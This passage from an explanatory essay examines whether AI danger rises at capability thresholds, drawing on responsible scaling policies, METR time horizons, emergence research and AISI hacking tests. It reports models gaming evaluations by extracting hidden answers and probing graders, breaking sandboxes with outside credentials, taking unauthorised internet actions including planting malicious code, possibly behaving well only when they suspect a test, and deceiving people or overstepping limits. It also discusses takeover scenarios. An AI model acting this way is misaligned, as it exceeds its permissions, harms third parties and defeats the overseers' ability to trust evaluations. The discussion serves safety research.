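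Cotra had reached a stronger conclusion four days earlier. After comparing METR's published findings with the wording of the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on progress that had actually occurred. Everyone involved was using the same definition but disagreed about whether the evidence met it.

The declaration also makes it unclear whether Anthropic's promise of external review applies yet. Anthropic promises such a review for any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The promise may not apply if Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its current models has. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

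### Why a drawn line can still be useful

A capability threshold, like a speed limit, can be useful even if danger rises smoothly on both sides of it. Precautions have a cost, so they usually become worth taking only above some level of danger. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. The precaution is worth taking once that chance passes 0.2%, even if the chance rises smoothly from 0.1% to 0.3% as models improve.

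This also means small mistakes about the line cost little. If the true chance is 0.21% and the company wrongly decides to do nothing, the expected loss is £50 million, which is small compared with the other two sums. The zone of ambiguity is therefore much less worrying if danger rises gradually than if it jumps, because with a jump, a model that the company judged to be just below the line might be far more dangerous than the one before it.

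In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung similarly proposed that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would create that much risk. Companies would base their decisions mostly on those abilities, because nobody can yet estimate the risk itself reliably. A capability threshold is then a practical substitute for a risk threshold, much as a speed limit is a substitute for a limit on the chance of a fatal crash.

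Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, calls such abilities tripwires. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he suggested choosing abilities that are linked to a plausible path to catastrophe and that would make the risk very high if nobody took precautions. Developers could then use tests that any model with the dangerous ability should pass. Failing such a test would suggest that a model lacks the ability, and developers would need to look more closely at any model that passed. This approach doesn't assume that the danger begins suddenly at the tripwire.

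Early versions of Anthropic's policy used a safety margin to make up for imprecise tests. The company planned to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to keep a sixfold margin between its warning line and the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the warning line could then grow fourfold before its next test without reaching the dangerous level. This works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, admitting that it could not predict the right size with confidence and that some of its tests had not been designed to establish a margin. It considered the risk small while abilities were improving smoothly.

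Drawing the line in advance also gives a company's staff a commitment to hold it to when it is about to release a profitable model and can easily think of reasons why the model is safe. Anthropic says its policy led it to build stronger safeguards sooner. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, and governments have since used the idea in laws that require developers to publish their safety plans.

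### Lines that trigger late, or move

Developers mostly write their own limits and measure their own models against them, whereas a speed limit works because the police measure the speed and drivers can't change the limit.

A margin of safety lasts for less time as progress accelerates, so checks can come too late. With 9-fold growth a year, a sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months, but with 81-fold growth it lasts less than five. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so at the faster pace its models could use up the margin between one report and the next. Outside checks take longer. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date the risk report covered.

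By February 2026, Anthropic's models were too capable for most of its autonomy tests to be useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement about automated research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the work well, but their employer's plans depended on the answer. METR was later given access to private data, which was a clear improvement, but this still depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic decided what the public could see.

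Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one. He would like them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because that is the point of committing in advance. Policies need to change as people learn more, but he wants much stronger justification for changes made while a decision is pending.

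The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this complaint some force. The company rewrote its policy two weeks after saying that AI R&D-4 was getting hard to rule out, and it narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration one week before the date its August report covered. But neither change shows bad faith. Anthropic published both with its reasons, and the July clarification makes sense for a company looking for a self-sustaining loop. The November declaration also counts against the simplest version of the complaint, since Anthropic could easily have kept saying the evidence was unclear.

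But by November the declaration required less of the company than it once would have. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge because, if one company paused, less careful ones might take the lead. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, objects that the new version abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

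Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, advocated the change. According to the same essay, he thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new version, points out that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that the company broke an unconditional promise, but it also means the old line was never as firm as it looked.

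A line is easier to defend if an independent body sets it and enforces it on every developer than if a company draws it for itself. Competition would then be a weaker reason to ignore the line, although the regulator would face the same zone of ambiguity. A company that must halt all development at a single line also has a strong motive to make its models appear to fall just below it. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for milder precautions. Several small steps would suit a gradually rising danger better than one large step, and a company would have less to lose by admitting that it had reached the next one.

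## What would show that a threshold is real, and what has been measured

Developers could set their thresholds better if they knew whether danger really changes at some level of ability. They can't find out directly, because nobody can repeat a catastrophe to see how often it happens. The absence of one is also weak evidence. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be about 99% likely if the chance were 0.1% a year, and still about 90% likely if it were 1% a year.

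Researchers measure stand-ins for catastrophe, such as how often an AI completes a hard task like breaking into a simulated company, or how often it does something unsafe in a test. Inferring danger from these results takes further argument. A sudden rise in hacking ability might not bring a sudden rise in danger, because defenders can use the same model. Danger could also jump while every test score rose smoothly, if an AI passed the point at which a takeover became worth attempting.

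### Five tests of a claimed threshold

Five checks help to separate a real threshold from one that comes from the way people measured:

1. A mechanism predicts where the threshold lies before anyone sees the data. Anyone who knew the width of the Atlantic in 1910 could have worked out how far an aeroplane had to fly to take the speed record. Someone who searches 20 benchmarks for a leap, on the other hand, will probably find one. If each has a 10% chance of showing a leap through noise alone, there is an 88% chance that at least one does.
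2. The change appears on continuous measures as well as pass-or-fail ones. A tester can count the steps an agent completed, for example, and not just whether it finished.
3. Independent measures agree. If hacking takes off with one model and persuasion with a model two years later, there may be two narrow thresholds, but there is no general one.
4. Changes in tools, computing budget or permissions do not explain it. Otherwise the threshold may belong to the set-up and not to the model.
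5. If the claim is about a tipping point, the process continues when people withdraw their support. A fire that goes out when nobody adds wood was not yet sustaining itself.

A threshold can matter even if it disappears when ability is measured on a continuous scale, because some tasks require a minimum level of ability, as when an aeroplane that can fly only 90% of the way across the Atlantic can't make the crossing.

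No experiment can prove that a curve has a true jump, because one model is always some distance from the next. Testers can only narrow the gap, for instance by testing versions that developers save during training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* happens to include an example. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same two simulated networks. The earlier version completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the second. The later version completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. If AISI had tested only the later version, the improvement over previous models would have looked more abrupt than it was.

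### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about continuous measures since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper listed dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities really appeared this suddenly, dangerous ones might too.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. They assume that a model's chance p of getting each piece of an answer right rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has k pieces and only a perfect answer counts, the model scores about p^k, as in the 100-step plan. If the score is instead the number of mistakes, the average is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line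 as p rises. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the perfect-answer score from 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the largest models. When the researchers instead counted how many changes would correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote many more questions and found that small models were already doing better than chance. A short test easily misses this, because a model that is right 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

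Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at a large public collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the sudden abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other marking multiple-choice answers simply right or wrong. Finally, they produced "sudden" abilities on purpose in image-recognition networks that had shown none, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

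Wei answered that people often care about what all-or-nothing scoring measures, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is a fair argument that the jump in scores matters, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability improves suddenly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later gave stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes and compared their test scores with how well they predicted text. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then began to climb, even under continuous scoring. This bend in the curve looks real, but the researchers located it from their data, and it might look different on another scale of ability.

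The clearest case comes from the training of small language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a short period early in training when a model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. The improvement is visible in the model's loss, which is a continuous measure. During the same period, the model forms components that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. When the researchers altered the models' design to make these components easier to form, the improvement came sooner. This threshold therefore has a mechanism that people can use to move it. However, it concerns one modest skill during one training run, which is very different from a threshold for catastrophe.

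Charlie Snell and colleagues later tested whether it is possible to predict a leap in ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), they gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general skill. In some cases they could use this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without extra training. That warning is useful but short, because developers increase computing several-fold a year.

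Chance in training can also make a gradual change look sudden. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of a small model at each of several sizes, each copy from a different random starting point. At some sizes, certain copies learned a skill almost completely while others hardly learned it at all. The share of copies that learned it rose gradually with model size. A developer that trains only one model at each size would see a sudden jump from failure to success.

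Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many reported leaps were poor evidence of a jump in the underlying ability. They did not show that jumps are impossible or that smooth progress is safe. But their work gives developers a reason to track partial success on dangerous tasks, since it may provide some warning before the first complete success.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known continuous measure of planning ability. It is the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study paid people extra for speed or success and gave them up to eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task, then gave the same tasks to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025.

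METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. METR has to assume some smooth curve to get a single number from mixed results, so the time horizon of one model can't reveal a sharp limit on the length of its plans. A bend or jump would have to appear in the trend from model to model.

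METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The horizon had doubled more than 14 times in seven years.

Growth in AI time horizons does seem to have sped up. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives an even faster recent rate, about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold before. The essay connects the faster growth with reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once that kind of training takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing. If so, growth sped up because companies changed how they trained their models, not because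 the models reached a particular length of plan.

The trend is fairly robust to measurement errors. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, a forecast based on the seven-month trend would be off by about 23 months, and one based on the 4.2-month trend by about 14. Someone planning for steadily rising danger could tolerate that error, but someone who thinks danger begins at a horizon of, say, one month might prepare more than a year too late.

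The measure is now least reliable for the longest tasks, where it matters most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR has since added longer tasks, but very long ones are still few, and their human completion times are more often guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* therefore doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The figure is still a useful warning about forecasts, because the essay's forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within the first months of the year.

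Cheating has made the newest figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would mark them. The time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such runs. The cheating is evidence of a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure, and it is also unsafe.

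AISI has built a separate time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small units in which a model reads and writes). In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't yet know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

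Two organisations using different tasks have found similarly fast growth. But the hacking horizon depends on the token budget as well as the model. When AISI removes the token limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time even with the limit. AISI says this evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

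Planning ability may also have several parts that improve at different rates. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. A takeover would need all of these, so a software time horizon of several weeks wouldn't mean an AI could carry out a takeover plan of the same length.

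### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure should be less sensitive to the oddities of one test. To build its capabilities index, Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single ability level and each benchmark a difficulty level. Scores on a benchmark stay low while models are well below its difficulty, climb steeply as they reach it and level off afterwards. Epoch AI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

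A leap in scores on one benchmark may not reflect a threshold in ability. Scores on every benchmark rise steeply over some range of ability, so steady improvement produces a series of apparent leaps, each at a level set by the people who wrote the questions.

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to call a jump a discontinuity. The record was above the trend, which fits the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but the index shows no break of the kind a general threshold would produce.

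An index can rise smoothly even when a model suddenly improves at something dangerous, because a large gain in one skill out of 40 may hardly change the model's average score.

### The hardest simulated network

The most striking jump so far is in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run.

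Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The table includes this alongside other comparisons between an earlier and a later model.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
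|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Irregular's easy real-world challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| Irregular's medium challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% |
| Irregular's hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| The Last Ones completed | Claude Opus 4.6: 0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 30% |
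| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 of 32 | Claude Mythos Preview: 22 of 32 |

The bottom two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Last Ones is an older and more weakly defended network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The previous best model had already been getting halfway, but the pass-or-fail result doesn't show that progress, so the ability looks new.

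Zero Energy needs the same kind of graded measure. If GPT-5.6 Sol usually got most of the way in, a modest improvement could account for the result. If it couldn't take even the first step, the change would be much harder to call gradual. The true jump may also be smaller than the table suggests, because there were so few runs. A model with a true success rate of 26% would have a 1 in 20 chance of failing all ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 76% would have about the same chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11. In the 100-step plan, going from 26% to 76% requires cutting the errors per step about fivefold, which is a big improvement but not a discontinuity.

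The same two models' results on other measures also rose steeply, but less completely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared them on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on medium and hard challenges and more than quadrupled it on easy ones, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. The independent evidence therefore supports a large gain in hacking ability between the two generations, but doesn't show a single level at which hacking as a whole became possible.

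The result is also a poor guide to what would happen at a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. If all three models had the same advantages, these can't explain why two succeeded and one failed. AISI's stated aim in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way into a network that security experts had reviewed, which is a narrower question than whether they could beat defenders who were trying to throw them out.

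Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on its token budget. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as AISI let them use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million, so a model just short of finishing might finish with a larger budget alone. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect success rate, so only time and cost now distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

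AISI noticed a possible mechanism. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. An agent that can repair its tools doesn't have to give up when one fails, so this skill could plausibly turn many partial attacks into complete ones. But AISI described it after seeing the results. To make it a convincing explanation, someone would have to measure tool repair in several models and use those measurements to predict which models will complete the next network.

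### Fewer unsafe acts from a more capable model

Danger depends on a model's behavior as well as its ability, and Anthropic's sandbox tests suggest that risky behavior can become less common as ability increases. A sandbox is a sealed environment in which developers let an agent work. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its more capable successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

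The rate of unsafe acts fell about thirteenfold between the two Mythos models, which counts against judging danger from ability alone. If danger is roughly the chance that a model tries something harmful multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, the chance of success would have to rise thirteenfold to keep danger constant. That is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time, because its success rate can at most double. On these numbers, the more able model would be the less dangerous of the two.

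Other tests suggest that propensity varies a great deal between models of similar ability. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. These included the attempt Christiano described to slip malicious code into a public project. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, though both were among the strongest models of their time. The gap is wide, but the counts alone don't give each model's rate, which depends on how many runs it had.

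The trend isn't reliably downward either. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can look safer than its predecessors in one test and more dangerous in another, so a thirteenfold fall in one kind of misbehaviour may not mean a similar fall in others.

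A more serious weakness of the sandbox result is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

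The fall in unsafe acts could in principle come entirely from better recognition of tests. Suppose Mythos 5.2 has the same tendency to break out as Mythos 5, but never does so when it suspects a test. It would then break out in 39% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, it would break out in 3.1% overall, which is the rate Anthropic measured.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. AISI's 96% also comes from a different test. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often but had almost the same rate of unsafe acts. Developers had also just seen what agents could do outside their sandboxes, so they had good reason to train the behaviour away. However, a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

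Researchers can interfere with a model's internal workings to investigate more directly whether it behaves well because it suspects a test. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. When it suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Repeating this on a newer model would answer the question for that model, but only as far as the researchers had found the right patterns. Records of real use would help too, but only if the model can't tell that people are checking them.

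METR is generally cautious about tests of this kind. In its review of agents inside four AI companies, it put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents and the incentives that training creates. That ranking is probably right, although companies find and report real incidents unevenly.

### Observations each view would find hard to explain

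If danger grows by degrees, researchers should find intermediate cases wherever they look closely enough. The strongest evidence against this view would be two versions of one model, saved a day apart in training, where the earlier made no progress on a graded test of dangerous planning and the later completed it every time. A first catastrophe with no smaller accidents before it would be nearly as strong. Zero Energy is some evidence against the view, mostly because its builders were so surprised, but the partial gains on Irregular's challenges are what we would expect if danger grows by degrees.

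The claim that danger begins when an AI could overpower people is hard to test because it fits almost any record of good behaviour. A trustworthy AI and a patient, hostile one could both produce the 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox. Bad behaviour is more informative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took enormous risks for a pointless goal, which an AI carefully waiting for good odds would not do. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or appear to, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious actions to gain long-term power. People who expect a treacherous turn can reply that their claim is about agents that don't exist yet. They would find it harder to explain away a long series of far more strategic models that behaved just as well after researchers had suppressed their ability to recognise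 tests.

To test for a threshold at which AI agents become self-supporting, researchers could cut off the agents' funding. If agents that copied themselves perfectly kept running out of money even when nobody was trying to shut them down, the threshold would have to lie well beyond the ability to copy. If a population of agents instead kept growing for months without its owner's money, that would be hard to reconcile with some critics' view that escaped AIs could never compete.

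A developer could test the feedback loop in AI research in a similar way, by giving a mostly automated team a fixed number of computers for a year. If each doubling of software performance took longer than the last, the loop would probably not be sustaining itself. Spending would be an unlikely explanation for the acceleration if the doublings kept getting shorter. Few companies would want to hold a whole laboratory's computing constant while their competitors added more, but testing one team might be enough.

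Nearly all of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's test came from one model. This fits badly with the view that the danger comes from losing human input, since models with similar permissions should then cause similar trouble. But OpenAI's agents could be far less likely to attack anything when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which is just as hard to explain if ability alone matters.
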